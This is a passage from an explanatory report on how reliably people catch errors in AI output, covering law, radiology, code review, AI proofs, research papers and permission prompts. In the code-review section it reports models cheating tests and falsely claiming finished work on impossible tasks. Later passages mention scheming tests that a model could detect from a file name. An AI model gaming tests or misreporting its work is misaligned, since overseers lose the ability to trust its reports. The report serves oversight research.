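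We can't calculate a catch rate from these figures, because nobody knows how many invented citations lawyers removed before filing. Suppose each of the 361 decisions in 2026 concerned one bad filing. Those 361 filings could be what remained after lawyers caught about 10% of 400 drafts in which AI tools had invented citations, or 99% of 36,100 such drafts.

The number of misses is uncertain too. Charlotin notes that the database covers only court decisions, so it leaves out fake citations that judges and opposing lawyers overlooked or that no judge wrote about. The rise from 14 to 361 could therefore come from lawyers using AI more, judges looking harder, lawyers checking less carefully, or some combination of these. The database can't show how much each contributed.

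A lawyer's signature does not show that the lawyer checked anything. Anyone with access to a legal database can look up whether a case exists, even with little legal skill, so invented cases in a filing suggest that the lawyer more likely skipped the check than got it wrong. Pfefferkorn, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, says the problem has persisted despite court orders, formal ethics opinions and courses for lawyers. Heavy penalties have not ended it either. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes an Alabama case in which the court ordered a lawyer to pay more than $55,000 towards the other side's fees.

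Misdescribed cases are a better test of legal expertise than invented ones. A search can show whether a case exists, but someone has to read the case to find out whether it supports the argument. Lawyers still need to check the output of specialist software. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research by Magesh and colleagues in which AI tools that retrieve real legal documents before answering still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time.

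### Does expertise raise the catch rate?

Experience seems to help professionals reject a false AI finding, at least when they can see for themselves whether it is there. The most direct evidence comes from two small radiology experiments that compared more and less experienced readers.

In the first experiment, which Sánchez describes, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into the standard categories for how suspicious an image looks. The researchers wrote a suggested category for each mammogram and presented it as the output of a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. In the second experiment, reported in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans, once with AI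 and once without. On some scans the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm.

| Share of readings that were right | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, AI suggestion right | 79.7% | 81.3% | 82.3% |
| Mammograms, AI suggestion wrong | 19.8% | 24.8% | 45.5% |
| Brain scans with a harmless feature, no AI | 63.3% | 60.0% | 63.3% |
| The same scans, AI reports an aneurysm | 23.3% | 46.7% | 63.3% |

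When the AI was wrong, very experienced readers were right more often than inexperienced ones, by about 26 percentage points on mammograms and 40 points on brain scans. Without AI, the three experience groups were almost equally good at recognising these brain scans as normal, so the experienced readers' advantage came from sticking to that judgement after the AI had contradicted it.

The size of the advantage is very uncertain. Each group in the aneurysm study made only 30 readings of scans on which the AI raised a false alarm, so one unusually stubborn or trusting reader could change the result a lot. The mammography figures have no baseline for radiologists working without AI, and radiologists who rejected the AI's category but chose another wrong one were still counted as wrong. But other studies also suggest that expertise helps. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*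 found that wrong AI feedback reduced accuracy in reading X-rays by 9.6% among students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often.

Some evidence points the other way. Evolution AI, a software company, describes radiology research in which neither years of experience nor specialist training reliably predicted who would do better with AI and who would do worse. This account is second-hand and comes from a vendor's blog, but it is a reason not to treat the results of the two small experiments as settled. Among the Greek teachers, years of teaching made no significant difference to the effect of the AI label. Teachers with a master's degree or doctorate, and those who were confident with technology, were significantly more inclined to leave a harsh mark in place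 when it came from an AI, while teachers without those traits showed no clear effect. Goulas and colleagues warn that the differences between these groups are uncertain, but their data contain no evidence that more education or familiarity with technology makes someone a better checker.

Expertise also offers less protection when the AI fails to mention something. Sánchez describes a study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 sets of images with and without AI prompts. When working alone, the typical reader found 71% of the cancers that the AI had missed, but only 39% when using the AI. The study was small, however, and included far more AI errors than readers would see in a clinic.

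Even an experienced expert can't detect some failures alone. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, software that warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Sánchez points out that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time. A doctor can recognise that a particular alert is wrong, but to learn how often the system fails, they need records from many patients, including those for whom no alert sounded.

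## How well do experts check AI-written code, proofs and research?

Experts find serious faults in AI-written code, proofs and research papers, but some of the clearest examples come from people who knew far more about the problem than an ordinary reviewer. Routine checking can be much less thorough. At one software company, the share of code changes reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68% while AI tools came to write most of the code.

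Software can do part of the checking for code and proofs. Automated tests run a program and compare its behavior with what someone expected, and proof-checking software can confirm each step of a mathematical argument. No comparable tool can determine whether a research paper's conclusions follow from its experiments.

### A company that doubled its output

Programmers usually propose a change to shared code in a *pull request*, which is merged into the code once colleagues have reviewed and approved it. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set engineers a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per person within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. The 564 who were active in at least three of those months averaged 21.2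 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company filled much of the gap with automated AI review, which went from covering about 19% of pull requests to about 84%. Human review became rarer and shallower. The share of pull requests on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at about half.

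The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This is what we would expect if reviewers had a fixed amount of attention and spread it over more code. However, a reviewer can also approve a change without comment after reading it carefully and finding nothing wrong.

When people did review AI-authored changes, they don't seem to have approved them without checking. A study by He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the mandate, those labelled as AI received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first human review to merging.

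The share of pull requests that developers merged fell gradually from 91% to 85%. He et al. call this essentially flat, but the unmerged share rose from 9% to 15%. Some of that increase could be due to reviewers rejecting bad code, but some could equally be due to developers abandoning AI drafts that had taken them little effort.

### Why a flat revert rate proves little

A *revert* is a change that undoes an earlier one, usually because the earlier one caused trouble. Reverts made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before, though they should have become more common if reviewers had started to let much more bad code through. He and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it is weak evidence that reviewers were catching faults.

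The trouble is that developers only revert faults that somebody notices. Suppose they submit 1,000 changes, 100 of them faulty. In each of these cases they end up reverting 10:

| | Faulty changes | Reviewers catch | Get through | Noticed later and reverted | Still in the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good review | 100 | 80 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Worse review, and fewer faults noticed later | 100 | 60 | 40 | 10 | 30 |
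| Worse review, but better code | 50 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 10 |

In the second case, the revert rate is the same even though the catch rate has fallen from 80% to 60% and three times as many faults remain in the code. This is plausible because people who no longer read code closely before merging may also understand it less well afterwards. In the third case, the reviewers have become worse, but the AI also makes fewer mistakes, which hides the decline.

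Developers can also repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one. He and colleagues looked for such repairs and found that, in the 7 or 14 days after an AI-authored change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository. But they could not see whether a fix touched the same files, and they would have missed faults that surfaced after 14 days or that somebody else repaired. They acknowledge that both measures miss defects, incidents and code that has become harder to maintain.

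### Review in public projects

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examines AI-generated pull requests, or proposed code changes, on GitHub, a website where developers share code. Most of the pull requests in the data set received no review, and AI agents did most of the reviewing that took place. When people were involved, they were often giving instructions to an agent rather than assessing the code themselves.

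*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers projects from AI developers and larger organisations with notable AI projects, where review is more common. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for AI pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but weighting the figures by contributor removed this gap. A few prolific contributors whose work gets little review could therefore explain much of it.

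*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that reviewers approved AI-assisted code faster, and with less scrutiny, when it came from contributors with little ownership of a project than when it came from core members. The pattern was reversed for code written without AI. The less-involved contributors may have used AI for easier tasks, though, which could explain the difference.

There is also some evidence that reviewers put more effort into AI-generated code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. He et al. found no difference in rounds at their company. A count of conversations also leaves out code that nobody discussed.

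All of these studies measure what reviewers did, but not how many faults they found or missed, so they don't give a catch rate. Automated tests can't supply the true number of faults, because they cover only the behaviour somebody thought to test and can themselves be wrong.

AI systems also sometimes pass tests by cheating. On coding tasks that are impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples, according to developers' own figures cited by Bowkis and colleagues. These tasks are an extreme case, but the results mean that anyone reviewing code that has passed its tests needs to check how it passed, as well as whether it does what the user wanted.

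### False proofs that look right

One false step can invalidate a proof even if every other step is correct, and the error can't be found by running the proof. In *Gödel Test*, Feldman and Karbasi (2025) gave GPT-5 five simple, previously unsolved problems in combinatorial optimisation, the mathematics of choosing the best option from a large but finite set. They supplied one or two relevant papers for each problem but withheld the answers they expected.

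GPT-5 produced nearly correct solutions to three of the five problems that Feldman and Karbasi set, and failed on the other two. In one of the failures, it proposed the algorithm they had in mind, but its analysis was wrong. Such output could easily mislead a reader who checks whether the answer looks right and skims the argument. Feldman and Karbasi were better placed to find the gaps than most referees would be, because they had set the problems.

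On one of the three easier problems, GPT-5 derived a different result from the one the researchers had conjectured. When they checked it, they found that GPT-5's solution was valid and their conjecture was false. A grader who only compared the answer with the expected one would have rejected correct work.

Confidence is a poor substitute for expert review, even when it comes from the company that built the AI. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) presented an internal model's attempts at ten research-level problems set by leading mathematicians, and acknowledged that such attempts are hard to verify without expert review. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, OpenAI considered at least five of the attempts likely to be correct after experts had commented. Another attempt that OpenAI had been confident in turned out to be wrong.

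### What a formal proof leaves for people to check

Mathematicians can avoid searching a proof for false steps by writing it in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. They write the theorem as a precise formal statement, then write the proof, and Lean mechanically checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. If Lean accepts a proof that has no placeholders for missing steps and no extra assumptions, the formal statement is almost certainly true.

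People no longer have to check the proof, but someone still has to judge whether the formal statement, with all the definitions it relies on, means what the mathematician meant. This might involve reading one page instead of several hundred, but people can still get that page wrong. In 2022, a reader noticed a typo in one of the formal problems in an OpenAI announcement. An assumption meant to be about a function g was written about a different function, f. Polu (2022), who had worked on the project, replied that the typo made the problem much easier. The AI's proof was valid, but for the wrong problem. Student contractors had written the formal statements, and Polu added that this was not the first such mistake.

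A correct formal proof also doesn't guarantee that the written proof beside it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a small example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They wrote a deliberately wrong proof of a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked a version of ChatGPT to translate it into Lean, it returned a proof with the correct factors. Lean accepted that proof, which a reader could mistake for confirmation of the original.

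Bastounis and colleagues found the same mismatch in a much more important case, the solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that OpenAI announced in September 2026. The problem is a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and OpenAI released a Lean proof with its solution. According to OpenAI's paper, bounding one quantity takes four extra derivatives of a function, but the closest Lean result assumes five and is therefore weaker. In another place, the Lean proof reaches a different bound by a different argument.

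Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen, one of the three, thinks the Lean code reflects a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. A mathematician who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can still rely on the Lean proof after checking the formal statement, but one who wants to use an intermediate result from the paper has to check that result separately.

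Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully into a formal language is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the provably unsolvable task of deciding for any program whether it will stop. That rules out a method that works on every text, but it doesn't prevent a mathematician from checking one particular theorem.

Lean can't check whether a result is new or properly credited. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* gave a Lean proof for each of its ten results. According to Scientific American, experts who read the nearly 250-page paper found that two of its most exciting results used existing ideas without citing them properly.

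### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, largely written by an unreleased model, on 372 groups of results. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that in late November OpenAI had supplied Lean proofs for about 42% of the main results. Readers had to rely on the written argument for the rest, and OpenAI acknowledged that some of these results could contain errors.

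A day after releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which the other two depended, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

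Accounts differ on who found the errors. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error that led to the withdrawals, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said an internal audit had uncovered the problems. In both accounts, any checks OpenAI made before publication had missed them.

Of the 722 manuscripts, 17 (2.4%) were withdrawn or revised. This counts only problems caught early, so it is a poor guide to how many manuscripts are wrong. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the proofs to be correct or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. According to Infobae, he is mainly concerned about the results without Lean proofs.

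Many of the manuscripts are hard to check because they are hard to read. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Rejecting a paper for this reason would keep out a true proof as surely as a false one. In signal detection theory, this is a strict threshold rather than sensitivity, which is the ability to tell true proofs from false ones.

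The amount of work to check is also a problem. At one week per manuscript, one person would need about 14 years to read all 722 carefully. Individual proofs can be very long. In late October, OpenAI said its model had proved part of another famous problem, about the mathematical foundations of particle physics, in 1,147 pages. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI has withheld the proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it, and that the committee wants to be convinced the proof is correct before releasing it.

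### AI research in front of the best available judges

No tool checks research the way Lean checks proofs, so almost everything depends on the reviewer's judgement. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used unusually well-prepared reviewers. The team took the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect that the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model learned from.

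An AI agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, computing power for experiments and $3,000 of model use to answer each of two questions and write a paper. Researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results as if reviewing for a top conference. They rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6, and rated their own confidence at 4 and 5 out of 5.

The agents had completed all the engineering and supplied code to reproduce every result, but the reviewers objected to their reasoning. One agent had tried a few signals from inside the model without success and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap". David Africa, who reviewed the other paper, found that the agent seemed to have hand-picked the personality traits it tested and that one of its measures might be circular. Someone who only checked that the code ran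 and the numbers matched would have missed these problems.

These judges had spent months on the same question. They knew which approaches a competent researcher would try and what data a convincing answer would need, and they could compare the work with their own findings. An ordinary reviewer may have a few hours and no particular knowledge of the question.

The same closeness could have made the reviewers unfair. They knew an AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own way of answering the question. Some were also co-authors of the study, whose core team includes people known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. Kirgis and colleagues disclose these possible biases and have released the reviews so that others can judge.

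Bias probably doesn't explain the rejections, because both papers had obvious faults and exceeded the conference's page limit. But these faults also made the papers easy to reject, so the study can't show whether such reviewers would catch a subtle error in a well-written paper. It also can't show how often they would reject good work, because it included no good papers.

### How reliable is ordinary peer review?

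Reviewers also miss errors in human research, which makes it a natural comparison for how well they check AI-written papers. NeurIPS asks its reviewers to examine a paper's main arguments but doesn't expect them to verify every line. In 2014 and 2021, it sent the same papers to two committees. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been rerun.

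Two committees can disagree on a quarter of all papers and still each reject half of the papers the other accepts. Both can be true if each committee accepts about a quarter of submissions. Out of 1,000 papers, each then accepts 250. If 125 of these are the same, each also accepts 125 that the other rejects, so they disagree on 250 papers. Two committees that picked 250 papers at random would disagree on about 375. Peer review is therefore more consistent than random selection, but a paper's acceptance still depends a lot on who reviews it.

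These figures measure how consistent reviewers are, not how many errors they catch. The two committees may have agreed on some papers only because both missed the same flaw, and disagreed on some sound papers because they had different views of the work's importance. Measuring the share of errors that reviewers catch would require giving them papers with planted errors.

Inconsistent review also makes it easier for weak AI papers to get accepted. Suppose each unsound paper has a 10% chance of acceptance. A developer who submits ten has a 65% chance of getting at least one accepted, and can announce that one without mentioning the rest. Kirgis and colleagues give this as a reason for caution about AI-written papers that have passed blind review. For example, one of three manuscripts by the AI system AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a 2025 workshop. This case is more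 informative than most because the number of submissions is public.

Even a good baseline for how well people check human research might overstate how well they will check AI research. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents to make mistakes that reviewers don't look for because human researchers rarely make them. In their example, an agent designs a test of whether a model is scheming, or secretly pursuing a goal of its own, and names the file "scheming_test.py". If the model can see the file name, it may realize it is being tested, which would make the result worthless. A reviewer could read the whole paper without thinking to check the file name. Bowkis and colleagues say that many errors in AI research are still relatively easy to catch, but they expect this to change as agents take on work that is harder to verify.

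## Why do people miss errors they could have caught?

Reviewers know enough to catch many of the AI errors they miss. The Greek teachers who left a wrong mark unchanged, for example, had a list in front of them showing which answers were correct. People miss errors like this because they look for evidence that the AI is right, because they have learned that errors are rare, or because a careful check doesn't seem worth the effort. Polished writing can also hide an error, and some AI mistakes may be so unlike human ones that nobody thinks to look for them. Researchers have tested some of these explanations much better than others.

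### Looking for evidence that the AI is right

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output and give too little attention to contrary information. *Confirmation bias* is the tendency to seek and favour information that supports what one already believes. Automation bias can lead to confirmation bias, because a reviewer who assumes the AI is right may interpret any evidence as support for its answer.

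Warning people that a system is unreliable doesn't always stop them from missing its errors. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review of AI in medical imaging, describes research in which clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong AI advice even though they knew the system was unreliable. Seeing errors firsthand may work better. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a survey of health professionals, users of generative AI said they verified about 70% of what it drafted. Users who had seen errors checked more, and checking fell as trust in the tools rose. Some of the remaining 30% may have gone unchecked through complacency, and some because experienced users sensibly concentrated on the passages most likely to be wrong, but the survey can't distinguish between these reasons.

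Recchia and colleagues studied people who had plenty of time to check AI answers. In their main experiment, 106 UK freelancers answered 48 two-choice questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. They then read a long answer from GPT-4, knowing that it was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and revised their estimates. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using generative AI, and gave a final estimate. For this research, half of the participants also received six questions that GPT-4 had written to help them evaluate its answer.

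GPT-4 answered 36 of the 48 questions (75%) correctly. Participants answered 73% correctly with the guidance and 74% without it, which is not a significant difference. Each participant spent about 16 hours on research, yet on average they did no better than someone who accepted every GPT-4 answer without reading it. They must have caught some wrong answers, but they rejected at least as many right ones.

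When GPT-4 was wrong, participants became more confident in its answer after reading it. Their own research should then have lowered that confidence, but on average it raised it further. The research still helped them somewhat to tell right answers from wrong ones, since their confidence rose less for the wrong ones.

Many participants' explanations suggest that they missed errors because they treated finding nothing against GPT-4's answer as evidence for it. One person who accepted a wrong answer about evidence law wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer." Finding nothing is good evidence only if the search would probably have found a problem had the answer been wrong. A surgeon might reasonably rely on such a search when checking an answer about surgery, but someone with no medical training and only 20 minutes can't.

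Recchia and colleagues also suggest that people may have become more confident whenever they found support for *any* of GPT-4's claims. This is a problem with long answers, which can be wrong even when most of their claims are true. Suppose one of an answer's ten claims is false. A reviewer who checks three at random has a 70% chance of picking only true ones, and may then become more confident in a conclusion that depends on the false one.

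Confirmation bias is a plausible explanation for these results, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. Both groups saw GPT-4's answer before doing their research, so we don't know how people would have done without seeing it. The easily available information on the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong may be misleading, in which case an open-minded reader could have gone wrong too.

The guidance failed partly because much of it was poor. Recchia and colleagues showed experts the guidance for the 12 wrong answers and asked which of GPT-4's questions would probably lead a non-expert towards the right answer. On average, the experts picked only 39% of the questions, and 55% of those GPT-4 had labelled high priority. Many of the questions would also have taken a long time to research properly.

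The guidance may have done some harm. People who received it gained less confidence in GPT-4's right answers than people who didn't, but just as much in its wrong ones. In the study's first wave of 67 people, those with guidance were significantly less accurate. The second wave of 39 people showed no such difference, so the difference in the first could be due to chance. Recchia and colleagues suggest that the extra work may have led people to follow the guidance mechanically instead of thinking critically about the answer.

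These results may not apply to very different settings. Recchia and colleagues tested only simple forms of help on two-choice questions, and they note that the bias might be weaker with expert judges or better methods. They also used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023. A current model would presumably get more of these questions right, but we can't tell from this experiment whether its remaining errors would be easier or harder to find.

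Reviewers can also be biased before they see any output. Recchia and colleagues give the example of a reviewer judging whether a powerful AI model is telling the truth when it claims to share human goals. If the model is usually right about other things, the reviewer may start out believing it, especially when their employer hopes for a favourable verdict.

### When errors are rare

A quarter of GPT-4's answers in this experiment were wrong. Errors are often much rarer in practice, and people are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. Psychologists call this the *prevalence effect* and have studied it mainly in visual search, where people look for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage check in which the share of targets that people missed was four times as high when 1% of the bags contained one as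 when 50% did.

People miss more targets when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) explains this mainly as a change in how much evidence people need before they report a target. They need more when targets are rare, so they usually raise fewer false alarms too. Their ability to tell targets from non-targets changes little. People may also give up sooner, since a long search rarely turns anything up.

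Demanding more evidence makes sense when targets are rare, but not when a miss does much more harm than a false alarm, as with a bomb, a tumour or a command that deletes a company's data.

People may also miss errors because their attention wanders. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for targets that were present in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. Haste doesn't seem to fully explain these misses. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, forcing people to respond more slowly did not help them find more rare targets.

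Professionals also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's breast-screening service, spreading them over nine months so that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later reviewed all 100 in a session where half of the cases had cancer. Radiologists missed a much larger share of the cancers during normal work than in that session, even though the images were the same.

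Feedback can make the prevalence effect worse. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments on road hazards and blood cells in which people became more reluctant to report rare targets only if they learned after each trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, people learn after nearly every trial that there was nothing to find. Quick feedback could similarly lead reviewers of AI work to expect very few errors, though it should also help them learn from their own mistakes.

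People can also become reluctant to report targets just because they know that targets are rare. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or non-cancerous. When the students knew that only 10% of the images were cancerous, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones, even though they received no feedback during the main test. Majority votes among seven students missed even more, as Condorcet's jury theorem predicts when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right.

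People who review a good AI system's work probably know that most of it is fine, and their experience keeps confirming this. We should therefore expect them to miss a larger share of its errors than they would if errors were common. But the evidence for this comes from people searching images for a fairly well-defined target, whereas a flaw in a legal argument can take many forms. None of these experiments varied how often an AI's writing or code was wrong.

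### What do approval rates show?

The nearest evidence from AI work comes from agents that ask permission before acting. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user to approve individual commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. They are much more critical of Claude's plans, rejecting 39% of those it submits for approval.

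We can't infer from a 97% approval rate how many dangerous commands people catch. If users see 1,000 requests, 10 of them dangerous, and reject 30, those 30 could include all 10 dangerous commands or none, so the catch rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. A perfect reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe. The higher rejection rate for plans doesn't show how many errors people catch either, since people can reject a sound plan because they want something else.

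The figure also leaves out commands that never produce a request. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission requests, and that about half of active command-line users have created rules that approve certain commands in advance.

Anthropic had a research vendor test how often people catch a dangerous command. The vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, so most of them could be recognised as dangerous from the information available.

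Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. We would expect this if a long run of safe requests teaches people to stop reading. However, the testers may also have been tired, and those who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked through fastest. The study didn't vary how common dangerous commands were, so it didn't directly test the prevalence effect.

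The 13.6% figure may be too low for people working on their own projects, because the testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where none of their own code was at risk. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, since it used the result to justify replacing manual approval with its automated check. Still, the true figure would have to be much higher than 13.6% to be reassuring.

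### The rising cost of vigilance

Someone who approves requests without reading them may be responding sensibly to their incentives. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that motivating people to check an AI becomes more expensive as the AI gets better. Reviewers have to keep making an effort on outputs that are almost always correct, so the pay needed to sustain that effort rises sharply, according to a summary of their argument in Knowledge at Wharton, the school's business publication.

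Suppose a careful check takes effort that a reviewer values at $1, and always finds and fixes any error. The employer can't see how carefully the reviewer works, so it pays a bonus for each output that turns out to be correct. If the AI is wrong one time in ten, a careful check raises the reviewer's chance of getting the bonus by 10 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $10 to make the check worthwhile. If the AI is wrong one time in a hundred, the bonus must be at least $100, and if it is wrong one time in a thousand, $1,000. The employer also has to pay this bonus on nearly every output, because nearly every output is correct.

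Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a general version of this. Let p be the probability that the AI's output is wrong, and q(e) the probability that a reviewer who makes effort e corrects a wrong output. The final output is then correct with probability:

1 − p × (1 − q(e))

If the reviewer gets a bonus R for each correct output, a little more effort raises their expected pay in proportion to R × p × q′(e), where q′(e) is the rate at which extra effort improves the chance of a correction. The reviewer will make more effort until this gain equals the cost of the extra effort, c′(e). To sustain a given level of effort, the employer therefore has to pay:

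R = c′(e) / (p × q′(e))

As p falls, R has to rise in proportion to 1/p.

More complicated bonuses don't fully avoid the problem. Yin and colleagues show that whenever pay depends only on whether final outputs are correct, the pay needed to sustain effort grows without limit as the AI's error rate, p, approaches zero. But their lower bound on this pay rises much more slowly for complicated schemes. For a reviewer who cares only about average pay, the bound is proportional to log(1/p). When the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, 1/p becomes 100 times as large, but log(1/p) only triples. A clever scheme might cost far less than a simple bonus, though the theorem doesn't guarantee that one exists.

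The argument also depends on paying for correct outputs instead of for corrections. If the employer in the example could recognise genuine corrections, it could pay $1,000 for each one. With an AI that is wrong one time in a thousand, this would average only $1 per output. But the reviewer might go months without a payment, which would give many people little reason to stay alert. Yin and colleagues propose planting known errors and paying reviewers who correct them, so that the reward for effort no longer depends on how often the AI is wrong.

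These models treat reviewers as people who weigh effort against money. Doctors and engineers also care about their patients, their reputations and their legal liability, which may keep them careful when a bonus wouldn't. Still, some evidence supports the basic mechanism. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident.

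The same people gave the AI's predictions too little weight overall, mostly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes a similar pattern in research on automated diagnosis, where people rely more on more reliable systems, but not by as much as the extra reliability warrants. People therefore don't simply trust AI too much, since the same reviewer can wrongly accept one output without checking it and wrongly overrule the AI on the next.

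### Fluent and well-presented errors

When fully checking an output takes a lot of work, people may judge it by how it looks. This often works with human authors, since someone who writes clearly about a subject and cites relevant sources has usually studied it. It works less well with a language model, which can write fluently about almost anything, even when what it writes is false.

Oliveira and colleagues found that fluent language, a coherent structure and plausible-looking citations hid errors from people evaluating chatbot answers. The evaluators also tended to confuse different qualities of an answer, such as its correctness, its relevance and whether its sources supported it. If a company asks raters to score each quality separately but all the scores reflect one general impression, the separate scales don't provide separate checks. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026),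 which argues for stronger human oversight, says that users prefer fluent, agreeable and confident-sounding outputs even when such outputs make them less sceptical.

It is much less clear how far any single feature misleads people. Oliveira and colleagues did not present the same claims in fluent and clumsy versions, so they can't separate the effect of fluency from that of content. Measuring the effect of length, formality or citations would take the same kind of comparison, with true and false answers in each style. Citations would be helping if they led people to accept more true answers and fewer false ones, but if people accepted more of both, citations would be making them less careful.

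Psychologists have many relevant findings. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, mentions anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls people's estimates towards it, and satisficing, in which people stop looking once they find something good enough. A reviewer might stop too early in this way when an AI draft looks tidy. But the paper says that researchers have rarely applied these findings to people evaluating open-ended text.

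### Mistakes that no person would make

Reviewers who work hard can still miss errors because they look in the wrong place. People learn from dealing with each other which abilities go together. Anyone who can prove a difficult theorem can also count the letters in a word, so a reader who has checked the hard part of a colleague's work can safely skim the easy part. But an AI can get the hard part right and still fail at the easy part. Voudouris and colleagues observe in *AI alignment is a human problem* that current systems can solve expert-level problems but also fail in unintuitive ways.

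*Human Learning about AI* (2024) examines the hypothesis that people predict an AI's performance from what is easy or hard for humans. It gives the example of chatbots that miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry". If the hypothesis is right, reviewers will tend to spend too much effort on the parts that a person would find difficult. Bowkis and colleagues go further and expect automated AI safety research to contain more undetected systematic errors than human research does. They illustrate how this could happen with a test file whose name reveals the test.

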